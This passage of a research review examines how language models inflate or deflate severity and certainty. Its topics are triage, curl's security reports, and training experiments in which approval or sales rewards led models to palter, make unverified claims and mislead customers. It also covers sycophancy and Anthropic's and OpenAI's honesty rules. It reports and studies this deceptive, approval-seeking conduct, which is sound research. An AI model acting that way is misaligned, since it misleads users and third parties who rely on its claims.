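Wording can lower severity ratings as well as raise them. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that when a case included a remark playing down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high. In the e-mail report, too, a remark that nobody had claimed a takeover lowered the score. A user who adds "this is probably nothing" may therefore get an understated severity rating.

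In other recent tests, the tools leaned towards caution. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for doctors and reported the direction of its errors in their title, *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models recognised emergencies well but often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with cases that could be watched at home. Their overall accuracy was 89%, but half of the 50 cases were emergencies, so always answering "go to the emergency department now" would have scored 50%. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review of older and newer AI tools, not all of them language models, reports over-triage rates of 8% to 29% and under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2%.

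Overall, models rate medical urgency too high more often than too low, but there are many exceptions. It is therefore unsafe to correct for a general bias, for example by lowering every model rating by one level.

### False claims during disasters

Severity can also describe how much harm a false rumour would do. In *Beyond Truth Discovery*, Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026) collected 600 false claims from Reddit posts about hurricanes and wildfires. Three people judged whether each claim was believable and whether it would do serious harm if people believed it. For example, a false story that Disney World had flooded is believable but fairly harmless, while a claim that the US disaster agency was refusing to help victims could stop people from seeking aid.

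GPT-5.1 matched the majority label for believability on about 90% of the claims, but for harm on only 70%. Adding human-labelled examples raised its agreement on harm to 72%. People also found harm hard to judge. All three labellers agreed on 82% of the hurricane claims and 76% of the wildfire claims.

Yao and colleagues report how often the models agreed with people but not the direction of the disagreements. This leaves unclear whether GPT-5.1 mostly inflated severity by calling harmless claims harmful or mostly played down real dangers by calling harmful claims harmless. Since each judgement was a yes or no, the researchers could find out by counting the two kinds of error separately.

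### Asking for alarm

Most evidence about what models do when users ask them to make something sound alarming comes from people who receive the resulting text. One of them is Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Stenberg described how people use a model to write security reports: "Ask it to make it sound really horrible, and it will do that."

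A May 2025 report claimed to describe a "novel exploit" in curl, but the supposedly faulty function did not exist and the debugger output was made up. The report's main fault was fabrication, and its overstated novelty and severity both depended on that. Stenberg didn't know what the reporter had asked for, so this case isn't evidence that a request for alarm caused any of these faults.

The reporters also had a financial motive. The curl project paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg gave this as the reason "every report is labeled critical". A person can choose that label without help from a model. The project stopped paying at the start of February 2026, but Stenberg said a few days later that ending the payments might not make much difference.

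The reports improved soon afterwards, but perhaps not because of the money. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to March, when the project returned to the reporting platform HackerOne. Invented reports stopped being a problem, while reports overall rose to about double the 2025 rate. Models were also improving quickly at the time, so we can't separate the causes.

CVSS would allow a much better test, using the paired comparison described earlier. Assessors would score a neutral and an alarming report about the same flaw, and comparing their eight answers for each report would show where the request for impact had added severity.

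### What curl's maintainers found

By late 2026, curl's maintainers had a useful record of how models rate severity when nobody has asked them to alarm anyone. Anthropic runs a free service that scans important open-source programs for security flaws, and curl joined it in October. As Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes, the first report arrived on 5 November and listed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. The maintainers checked them all:

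| Maintainers' verdict | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| A vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| An ordinary bug, with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The five confirmed vulnerabilities included the one the scanner had rated medium. The scanner therefore rated 41 of the 45 findings too severely and 4 correctly.

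In most of these errors, the scanner found a real fault but called it a minor vulnerability when it was not a vulnerability. This is much milder than labeling every report critical. Stenberg concluded that the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Stenberg also called the problems more theoretical than those users report, because AI tends to find faults that no user has run into.

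Some of the gap exists because the maintainers had recently decided to be stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. A year earlier, they might have accepted more of the 36. They classed 80% of the reports here as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the year's other reports, but the stricter rule affects that comparison too.

The absence of understated findings proves little. When Stenberg wrote, the maintainers had not yet analysed the 23 other problems that the scanner had reported as ordinary bugs. Any vulnerability it had underrated would most likely be among those.

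Human reporters also tend to overstate severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), the lead developer calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, and estimates that the team could quickly judge over 90% of the reports of recent years to be below high severity. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg adds that both models and people are bad at telling bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity. A direct comparison of people and models is no longer possible, because all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding months involved AI to some extent.

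Missing context probably explains much of the problem. A model can detect from the code that a sequence of commands causes a crash. But whether the crash matters depends on whether anyone's program would ever run that sequence, and the maintainers know far more about that. This resembles the third error in the bug-report study, in which models gave higher severity ratings when information was missing.

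### Is overrating prudent?

When plenty of people are available to check a single case, there is a good argument that a model that isn't sure of the severity should err on the high side, because missing a serious flaw or a heart attack is much worse than checking a false alarm. The argument is much weaker when reviewers have to divide limited attention among many cases.

Suppose a security team must work through the 240 reports from the study by Feng and colleagues. Of these, 43 are Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium, 25 Low and 1 harmless. The team handles ten a day, starting with the highest rated and taking reports with the same rating in random order.

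| How the reports are rated | Average wait for a Critical report | Critical reports still waiting after 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| All correctly | 2.2 days | 0 |
| Correctly, except that four Critical reports are rated Low | 3.9 days | 4 |
| All one level too high, with Critical as the maximum | 6.1 days | 0 |
| All as Critical | 12.1 days | About 7 |

If every report is rated Critical, the ratings carry no information and a truly critical report waits five times as long as it should. The team would do better even with ratings that badly underrate four of the most dangerous flaws. Those four would wait about three weeks, but when everything is rated Critical, about seven such flaws wait that long by chance.

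Overrating does harm in this example because it erases distinctions. Raising every rating by one level puts the 77 High reports in the top category with the 43 Critical ones, and the team can no longer tell them apart. If the scale had no maximum, the same change would leave the order intact and do no harm. Overrating is therefore most harmful near the top of the scale, where telling cases apart matters most.

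Overstated ratings do even more harm if the team can't clear the queue. With time for only 120 reports, the team could handle every Critical and High report if the ratings were correct. If every report were rated Critical, it would handle about half of the reports in each of those two groups, leaving 21 or 22 truly Critical flaws unfixed.

Each reporter still gains by exaggerating. If one person labels a Low report Critical, it moves up by weeks, while each report it overtakes waits only a tenth of a working day longer, or about 15 minutes if the working day is two and a half hours. The harm appears when everyone exaggerates, so a model that makes this easy for every user at once is a bigger problem than one reporter who does it.

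The maintainers of curl also describe themselves as overloaded. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021 when a third arrived in autumn 2026. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg (2026) calls the third flaw one of the worst in a long time. The team brought its next release forward by a few weeks to fix it. That depended on someone noticing that this report was different from the rest.

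Hospitals face the same trade-off. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that over-triage diverts scarce resources to patients who need them less and can worsen crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes. A model that overrates minor cases can still miss serious ones. ChatGPT Health sent many people with trivial complaints to a doctor too soon and underrated about half of the emergencies.

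The defence also confuses how likely or severe something is with what to do about it. Suppose checking a report takes an hour and missing a real flaw costs 200 hours of repairs. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real flaw is above

$$\frac{1}{200} = 0.5\%$$

A model can report a 2% chance that a flaw is real, and a cautious team will still check it. If the model writes "probably real" to be safe, the team can't tell that flaw from one with a 60% chance. And if the team adds its own safety margin to a rating that already includes one, it counts the same caution twice.

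The curl project's rules let reporters be cautious about where they send a report without having to call the flaw critical. Since late October 2026, reporters have had to post flaws of low or medium severity in public and send more serious ones privately. Underrating a serious flaw could now expose it to attackers, so reporters who are unsure may still report privately, and the maintainers then decide how severe the flaw is.

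## Training experiments on approval, sales and votes

Models rated bug reports too severely even though nobody asked for impact, so training may cause part of the tendency to overstate. Researchers can test this by changing how they train a model and comparing its claims before and after.

### How approval becomes a reward

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then train it on people's preferences, in three steps:

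1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. They adjust the original model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the choices, with much the same effect.

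A slight preference for confident wording can grow in the third step. Suppose raters choose "The capsule lengthens sleep" over "The capsule may lengthen sleep" 55% of the time. The reward model will then score the confident sentence higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. If $p$ is the chance that the model writes the confident sentence before training and $p'$ the chance afterwards, ideal training gives

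$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\,0.2/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the odds grow about sevenfold. A model that used to write the two sentences equally often will now write the confident one 88% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same kind of amplification for answers that agree with the user.

Raters may prefer the confident sentence because they can't check it. Someone with the trial's results would see that even "may" overstates them, but to anyone else the hedged answer looks less helpful. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that preference training increased human approval without necessarily making answers more correct, and that raters mistook wrong answers for right ones more often. When the researchers used a better reward, the model gave more correct answers and its wrong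 ones misled people far less often.

Raters seem to dislike hedges more than they like emphasis. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82. Human raters also slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. Preference training may therefore teach a model to delete "may" rather than add "definitely", which would inflate certainty in a way that counting promotional words would miss.

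Newer reward models still penalise hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and had five reward models score them. All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

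However, the effect depends on what the rater rewards. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers used ratings from a model judge to train a model to describe images. The trained model used "appears to be" and similar hedges about twice as often as it had before training.

### Rewarding a shop assistant for satisfied customers

*Machine Bullshit* examines what happens when the reward is a customer's immediate satisfaction. The title borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that disregards whether it is true. In the paper's simulated shop, the customer can see only the prices of three products and asks which of them has a certain feature. The assistant also has a list of features. The researchers varied what this list said about the cheapest product, and compared the assistant's answers before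 and after preference training. For Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the results were:

| What the list said about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama 2 7B, changed similarly. This experiment is the clearest evidence that rewarding approval can cause a model to overstate, because the researchers knew exactly what each list supported. The customers approved answers before they could find out whether the claim was true. Ratings collected after delivery would probably have rewarded different answers.

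The researchers also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts. They asked it separately whether the product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their index of indifference to truth compares these beliefs with what the assistant told the customer:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average belief for products that the assistant said had the feature, $\mu_0$ is the average for the others, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and $q$ is the share of products for which the assistant said "yes". An index near 0 means the claims follow the beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means the claims are unrelated to the beliefs.

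Suppose an assistant's beliefs that four kettles switch off automatically are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, so $\sigma$ is about 0.32. If it says "yes" for the first two only, $r$ is $(0.8 - 0.2)/0.32 \times 0.5$, or about 0.95, and the index is 0.05. Other answers give these results:

| Kettles for which the assistant says "yes" | Index |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 | 0.63 |
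| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.05 |

The assistant in the last row always says the opposite of what it believes, and it gets the same low index as the honest one. Their values of $r$ have opposite signs. If an assistant says "yes" for all four kettles, the index is undefined because there is no second group to compare. The index therefore measures indifference to what the assistant believes, and it can miss inflation.

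Preference training raised the index by 0.285 (confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the model still had the information but had become less committed to reporting it. GPT-4o's index of 0.987 is harder to interpret, because that test used only cases where the prompt plainly stated a product's weakness. If the model believed nearly all of these statements, the index could be high simply because its beliefs hardly varied.

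A model judge also counted the paper's four categories of misleading language. In the shop, paltering increased by 57.8% after training, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) by 26.8%. On a broader set of 2,400 cases, in which assistants give advice or recommend products, the increases were only about 8% to 10%.

In one conversation, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant named the two products that had one. After training, it recommended a cheaper product that "may meet your requirement", without mentioning that the product list didn't give its filter type.

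Paltering also became more harmful to customers. The researchers estimated how much each category reduced the value customers got from their choices, on a scale specific to the shop. The estimated loss from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89, while the loss from unverified claims barely changed.

The counts of these categories are less reliable than the feature claims. The judge's instructions listed "might" and "could" as possible weasel words, so the judge might have counted a well-calibrated hedge as a fault. People also agreed poorly about which answers contained each category, with an alpha of 0.18 at best and 0.03 for weasel words.

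### Training models to win customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for beating a competitor. Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for real products. GPT-4o mini played 20 different customers and chose between the pitches without seeing the original product description. The researchers then trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the experiment with campaign speeches and social media posts about the news.

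The prompts asked for both impact and accuracy. For example, the models had to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". GPT-4o then checked the pitches for deceptive selling, and the speeches and posts for numbers that did not appear in the source. The table shows the results of training with text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
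|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Most of the rates rose but stayed low. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look worse by reporting relative increases and by combining results from different experiments. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama without text feedback, where deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise came with text feedback, where sales rose by 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures likewise combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

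The 14.0% rise is about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training.

El and Zou found stronger evidence in sales when they described the simulated customers by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. The share of Llama's pitches that were flagged then rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training, and it rose in all three runs. But when they described voters this way, training did not increase invented numbers on average.

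Models can also become more successful without making more things up. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing fewer invented numbers, and training on successful political conversations similarly made open models more accurate.

People also tended to prefer the trained model's pitches. In 925 comparisons, 38 participants chose the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback 56.2% of the time. El and Zou treated these choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them, so their p-value makes the result look more certain than it is. The test also doesn't show that misrepresentation made the pitches more appealing.

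The main limitation is that these checks, like the accuracy scores in the persuasion experiments, could miss inflation. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. One trained version's pitch mentioned "high-quality materials" and the other's "silicone", neither of which was in the product description. A check for deceptive selling may well miss "high-quality", and a check for new numbers in speeches would not catch a candidate being called "historic". Inflation could therefore have increased much more than the table suggests, or not at all.

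### Earlier stages of training

Preference training can cause overstatement, but it may not be the main cause in the models people use. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, in three open models at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, which came before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

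Sycophancy differs from inflation, but confident errors show a similar pattern. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning alone raised confident errors from 0.28% to 1.16% of answers in one open model.

Other evidence also points to preference training. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, only models with preference training used more expressions of certainty than hedges. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) reports that a user's stated opinion raised one open model's agreement by 19 points before preference training and by 42 points after.

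Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer because the user's opinion strongly affects it, or because it held its original answer weakly. Post-training mostly changes how firmly a model holds its answers, so counting changed answers can mislead researchers about which stage made it sycophantic.

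### Abstracts as examples to imitate

Supervised fine-tuning can only be as good as its example answers. For summaries of research, the examples are often the papers' own abstracts, because millions of them are available. Since many abstracts contain spin, a model that imitates them could learn to spin results too.

In *Less is More*, Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026) checked how well 10,000 biomedical articles supported their abstracts. On AlignScore, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 1, the median was 0.63 and the lowest tenth scored below 0.47. The four measures they used often disagreed, so we can't use these scores to determine what share of abstracts overstate their findings.

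The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, on different selections of abstracts and had it summarise 500 other articles. The table shows how well the articles supported its summaries. FineSurE, a second measure, uses a model judge to check each sentence for errors.

| Abstracts used for training | AlignScore | FineSurE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | 0.847 |
| 5,000 chosen at random | 0.825 | 0.913 |
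| 5,000 with the highest AlignScores | 0.883 | 0.957 |
| All 100,000 available | 0.828 | 0.935 |

Training on a small, well-chosen set of examples gave better FineSurE and AlignScore results than training on the full set, which was 20 times its size. The FineSurE gain is more convincing because the researchers used AlignScore to choose the examples. The full set did better on a third measure, which also covers coherence and relevance.

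Even randomly chosen abstracts improved both scores in the table, so this experiment gives no sign that imitating abstracts makes summaries less faithful. But neither score measures spin. An article can fully support a selective abstract, and it will appear to support an exaggerated one if its discussion section makes the same claim. Selecting abstracts by their level of spin would require checking them against the trial's results and registered plan.

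### From small open models to commercial ones

The experiments in the shop and with simulated audiences used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and rewards that the researchers chose for them. They show that training for approval or sales can increase unsupported claims, but they can't establish how much of the overstatement in a commercial model comes from such training. That's because developers use many other rewards and rarely release versions of a model from each stage of training.

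Evidence from current models also suggests that training for approval doesn't make every claim stronger. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* found that recent frontier models resisted pressure to agree more than the open models did, possibly because of a training step that the open models lack. GPT-6-astra, as described earlier, often weakens claims it is asked to check.

Companies can, however, add this kind of training themselves. El and Zou used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o mini to win simulated customers, and its share of sales rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. They don't report whether its pitches became more deceptive. The service rejected the same training for election speeches but had no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

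### Training models to match words to evidence

If rewards for confident wording are part of the problem, developers could correct the rewards. Fein and colleagues identified the pattern of internal activity in each reward model that corresponded to hedging and removed it from the calculation. The reward models then penalised hedges less, and their average accuracy on a standard test stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a language model with the corrected scores, so the effect on its writing is unknown.

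Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained the language model itself to attach a confidence score to each sentence of its answer. They estimated the model's internal confidence by having it answer the same question several times and checking how consistent the answers were. They then rewarded the model for scores that matched this estimate, giving extra weight to good answers for which it had also accurately predicted how well its scores would match. Another model turned the scores into hedges.

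Training raised the match between stated and internal confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3 8B. Even with prompts designed to help, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61. The training, which used trivia questions, also worked on quite different tasks.

But a model can match its words to its own confidence and still claim more than the evidence supports. After this training, Llama answered only 41% of questions correctly. A model that has read a spun abstract might answer every time that the capsule lengthens sleep. Its answers would all agree, so the method would reward it for sounding certain.

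Models may already contain some of the information they need to match their certainty to the evidence. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), researchers could read the strength of the evidence for a medical claim from models' internal activity, although the models did not grade it accurately when asked. Adjusting that activity directly in six models did not control how certain their answers sounded.

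Another option is to edit a model's answers without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives a second model a list of hedges that fit a target level of confidence and has it rewrite the answer to match. Something still has to set that target, and the rewritten answer can only be as well calibrated as the target.

It is unknown whether any of these gains would hold when users ask for impact. The main experiments by Liu and colleagues use questions and reasoning problems, not persuasive writing. Their final step also lets users specify a style and an audience, so a request for urgent, punchy prose at that point might remove the hedges again. Researchers could test this by running the paired comparison on a model before and after the training.

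A more direct remedy would be to reward claims that match the evidence, for example by using the overstatement scores that James and colleagues trained models to give. But their scale runs only from well-stated to overstated, so the reward would also need to penalise understatement.

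## When honesty should limit a request for impact

Developers have to decide when a model should keep its claims within the evidence before they can reward it for doing so. Someone who asks for a rousing speech may want exaggeration, and the audience may expect it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for how their models should behave, and both use them in training. Both companies allow one-sided writing on request, but they differ on the model's obligations to readers.

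### Sincere and performative assertions

In the January 2026 constitution for Anthropic's Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith set a higher standard of honesty than most people live by. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift. It also should not create false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. If someone asks Claude what a trial found, mentioning only the favourable results could break this rule, even if every sentence is true.

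These honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, which a speaker offers as their own view of what is true. A performative assertion is one that "both speakers know" does not directly express the speaker's own view. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude can include claims it doesn't believe without lying, though it may add a caveat.

Not every persuasive essay is acceptable. If a user wants help misleading someone else, the constitution's rules on harm apply instead of its rules on honesty. Under the harm rules, Claude should weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether those people consented or are especially vulnerable. Askell and Carlsmith also don't want Claude to produce deceptive essays or summaries, so the harm rules can forbid a text that the honesty rules allow.

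Suppose an online shop with 300 lamps in stock uses Claude as its sales assistant. Claude should not tell a shopper that only two are left, because the constitution forbids creating false urgency against users' interests. If the shop's owner instead asks Claude to write an email containing the same sentence, Claude deceives nobody in the conversation, because the owner knows the sentence is false. Only the harm rules can stop Claude from writing it, which can seem odd because the shopper reads the same false sentence in both cases.

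The constitution also sets a higher standard for what Claude does unprompted than for what a user requests. Most requests for impact don't mention exaggeration. If a user writes "make this more compelling" and Claude adds an unsupported "unprecedented", the exaggeration was Claude's choice, so the more lenient standard for requested content arguably doesn't cover it.

### Defaults that a user can override

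The rules in OpenAI's Model Spec have different levels of authority. Users can't override the strictest safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), they can override the rules on truthfulness and objectivity, but only with an explicit instruction. Weaker rules, which OpenAI calls guidelines, can also be overridden by what the context implies.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models that by default they should not mislead users, developers or third parties, either by making false statements or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Because it includes third parties, this rule directly protects the readers of a text, which Anthropic's honesty rules do not.

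The same version allows one-sided arguments. In one example, a user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. OpenAI approves of a response that simply makes the case, and counts it as a violation if the model refuses because such a limit could do harm.

Under these rules, "Make this more persuasive" is not an explicit instruction to lie, so the model should still avoid false claims. "Say the trial proved it, even though it didn't" is explicit, so it overrides that default. Only the stricter safety rules and OpenAI's usage policies then limit what the user can get.

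It is less clear whether a model should keep hedges when a user asks for impact. Expressing uncertainty is only a guideline, so a request for punchy prose might justify removing them. But changing "the capsule may lengthen sleep" to "the capsule lengthens sleep" also changes the claim, which the rule against misleading people could forbid. Under the guideline, models should express uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, but the user's readers may have more at stake than the user.

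In another example, a user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article. OpenAI approves because the model isn't lying if the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". Readers of satire don't expect truth either, so the statistics wouldn't mislead them. If the user wanted the same statistics for a press release, the user would still know they were invented, but journalists would not. A test that considers only the user's expectations would wrongly allow that request.

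| Request or situation | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| A white lie to comfort the user | Not allowed | Not allowed by default |
| A one-sided essay | Allowed | Allowed |
| A false claim, requested by the user, that will mislead readers | Depends on the harm | Not allowed by default, but an explicit instruction can override this within the safety rules |
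| Expressing uncertainty | Part of honesty | A guideline that context can override |

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when a user's draft already overstates the evidence. In October it reorganised the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users can still ask for a particular viewpoint, but models should not guess which one a user would like.

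The changes to OpenAI's Model Spec probably make little difference to requests for impact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the two versions are similar in philosophy and practice, and that explicit instructions can still override the same class of rules. Mowshowitz mainly criticized the new examples because many have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

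### How well models follow the rules

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The test averages fewer than three conversations per part, so it can't show how well a model follows any single rule. Most of the conversations were simple, everyday requests, and GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own.

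*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a similar audit by outside researchers, checked whether older models followed their own companies' rules, using those same models as judges. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar, so self-preference does not seem to have raised the scores much. The comparison with Google is weak because Google's rules came from a 2022 paper about an earlier chatbot.

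The audit also found that a model can break a rule by doing the right thing. One of OpenAI's rules required models to respond to emergencies with a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models instead explained how to perform CPR, which can save a life, and the judges marked them down. A rule such as "never state a claim more strongly than the evidence supports" could likewise penalize good responses if a judge applied it to every cheerful adjective in an advertisement.

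Neither study reports how often models inflate claims when users ask for impact. A researcher could test this by giving a model the same draft twice, once with the instruction "make this more persuasive" and once with "make this more persuasive, and exaggerate if it helps". Under OpenAI's rules, only the second instruction permits false claims. If the model exaggerated equally in both cases, it would be treating a request for impact as permission to mislead.

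### The argument for complying

The exemption for performative assertions suggests a general argument that honesty should never limit a request for impact:

1. A user who asks for impact knows that the resulting text is advocacy.
2. Advocacy can't deceive someone who knows it is advocacy.
3. A model that doesn't deceive the user doesn't lie.
4. If a model doesn't lie, honesty gives it no reason to hold back.

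The argument works well for a student who asks for a speech in favour of abolishing homework. The student knows the speech is one-sided, the audience knows that speakers in a debate don't choose their sides, and an opponent will reply. It would be silly for a model to add that some studies support homework.

The first premise fails for many other requests. Suppose a museum's fundraiser asks a model to make a paragraph stronger, and the paragraph says that a leaking roof has let water into two galleries. The fundraiser probably wants better prose and expects the facts to survive, as they would with a human editor. If the model writes that water has damaged the collection, the fundraiser has no reason to treat this as a performance. The claim therefore doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of a performative assertion, which requires both sides of the conversation to know that it is one.

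The model's own remarks can also be sincere assertions. If it introduces the new paragraph with "Here is a stronger version that keeps all your facts", that sentence is a false statement outside the advocacy.

The second premise is mistaken because readers can know that a text is advocacy without knowing which of its claims are exaggerated. A fundraiser who expects some exaggeration would still have to ask the curators whether "damaged the collection" is exaggerated. In the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's sense that a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated with how many of the persuader's claims were inaccurate. Users who read a polished draft of their own text may do better if they know the subject, but many ask for help with subjects they don't know well.

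Even if the user knows exactly which claims go too far, the third premise leaves out everyone else, including the museum's donors, who did not ask for an exercise in persuasion. Askell and Carlsmith define deception as trying to create false beliefs that someone hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. The user's own consent does not extend to the donors.

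A performative claim can also become sincere when someone else repeats it. Suppose a model falsely writes "water has damaged the collection" in a requested appeal. The fundraiser believes it, signs the letter and sends it to 2,000 donors as a statement of fact. On most definitions the fundraiser hasn't lied, because lying requires saying something you believe to be false. If the model was only performing, it hasn't lied either. The donors are still wrong about the collection, so checking only whether anyone lied will miss the problem.

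### Lying, misleading and bullshit

The fourth premise assumes that honesty only forbids lying. In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), the philosopher Jennifer Saul argues against treating the line between lying and misleading as morally important. She defines lying as saying something you believe to be false in a setting where you take yourself to be vouching for its truth, leaving aside slips of the tongue and figures of speech such as irony. Actors on stage aren't lying, because they aren't vouching for their lines. This is close to Anthropic's distinction between sincere and performative assertions.

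Saul then asks whether misleading someone with a true statement is better than lying. In one of the book's examples, a host who wants to kill a guest with a peanut allergy cooks the meal in peanut oil. When the guest asks about peanuts, the host truthfully answers that there are none in the food. Avoiding a lie doesn't make the murder any less wrong. Saul concludes that misleading is not generally better than lying, although there are exceptions.

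People usually defend misleading statements by saying that listeners share responsibility for the conclusions they draw, and can ask another question if they want to be sure. The guest could have asked about the oil. This defence is weaker for written texts. Someone who reads a press release can't question the model that wrote it, and often doesn't know that a model was involved. A model that uses only true statements may still mislead the reader.

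A model can also fail by producing bullshit, which in Harry Frankfurt's sense is speech that disregards the truth. Frankfurt considered bullshitters a greater enemy of the truth than liars, who have to keep track of the truth to depart from it. Suppose a model adds "the first study of its kind" to a draft because the phrase sounds impressive, without searching for earlier studies. The model isn't lying, because it doesn't believe the claim is false, and the claim may turn out to be true. It is still at fault because it would have written the phrase whether or not the claim was true.

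Users can ask whether a claim depends on the evidence without settling whether a language model can care about the truth. If the model would have used the same word whatever the search had found, the reader learns nothing from it.

### Advocacy, responsibility and paternalism

Defenders of compliance can reply that advocacy is respectable. Nobody expects a defence lawyer to argue the prosecution's case, and courts may reach better decisions because each side argues its own case as strongly as it can.

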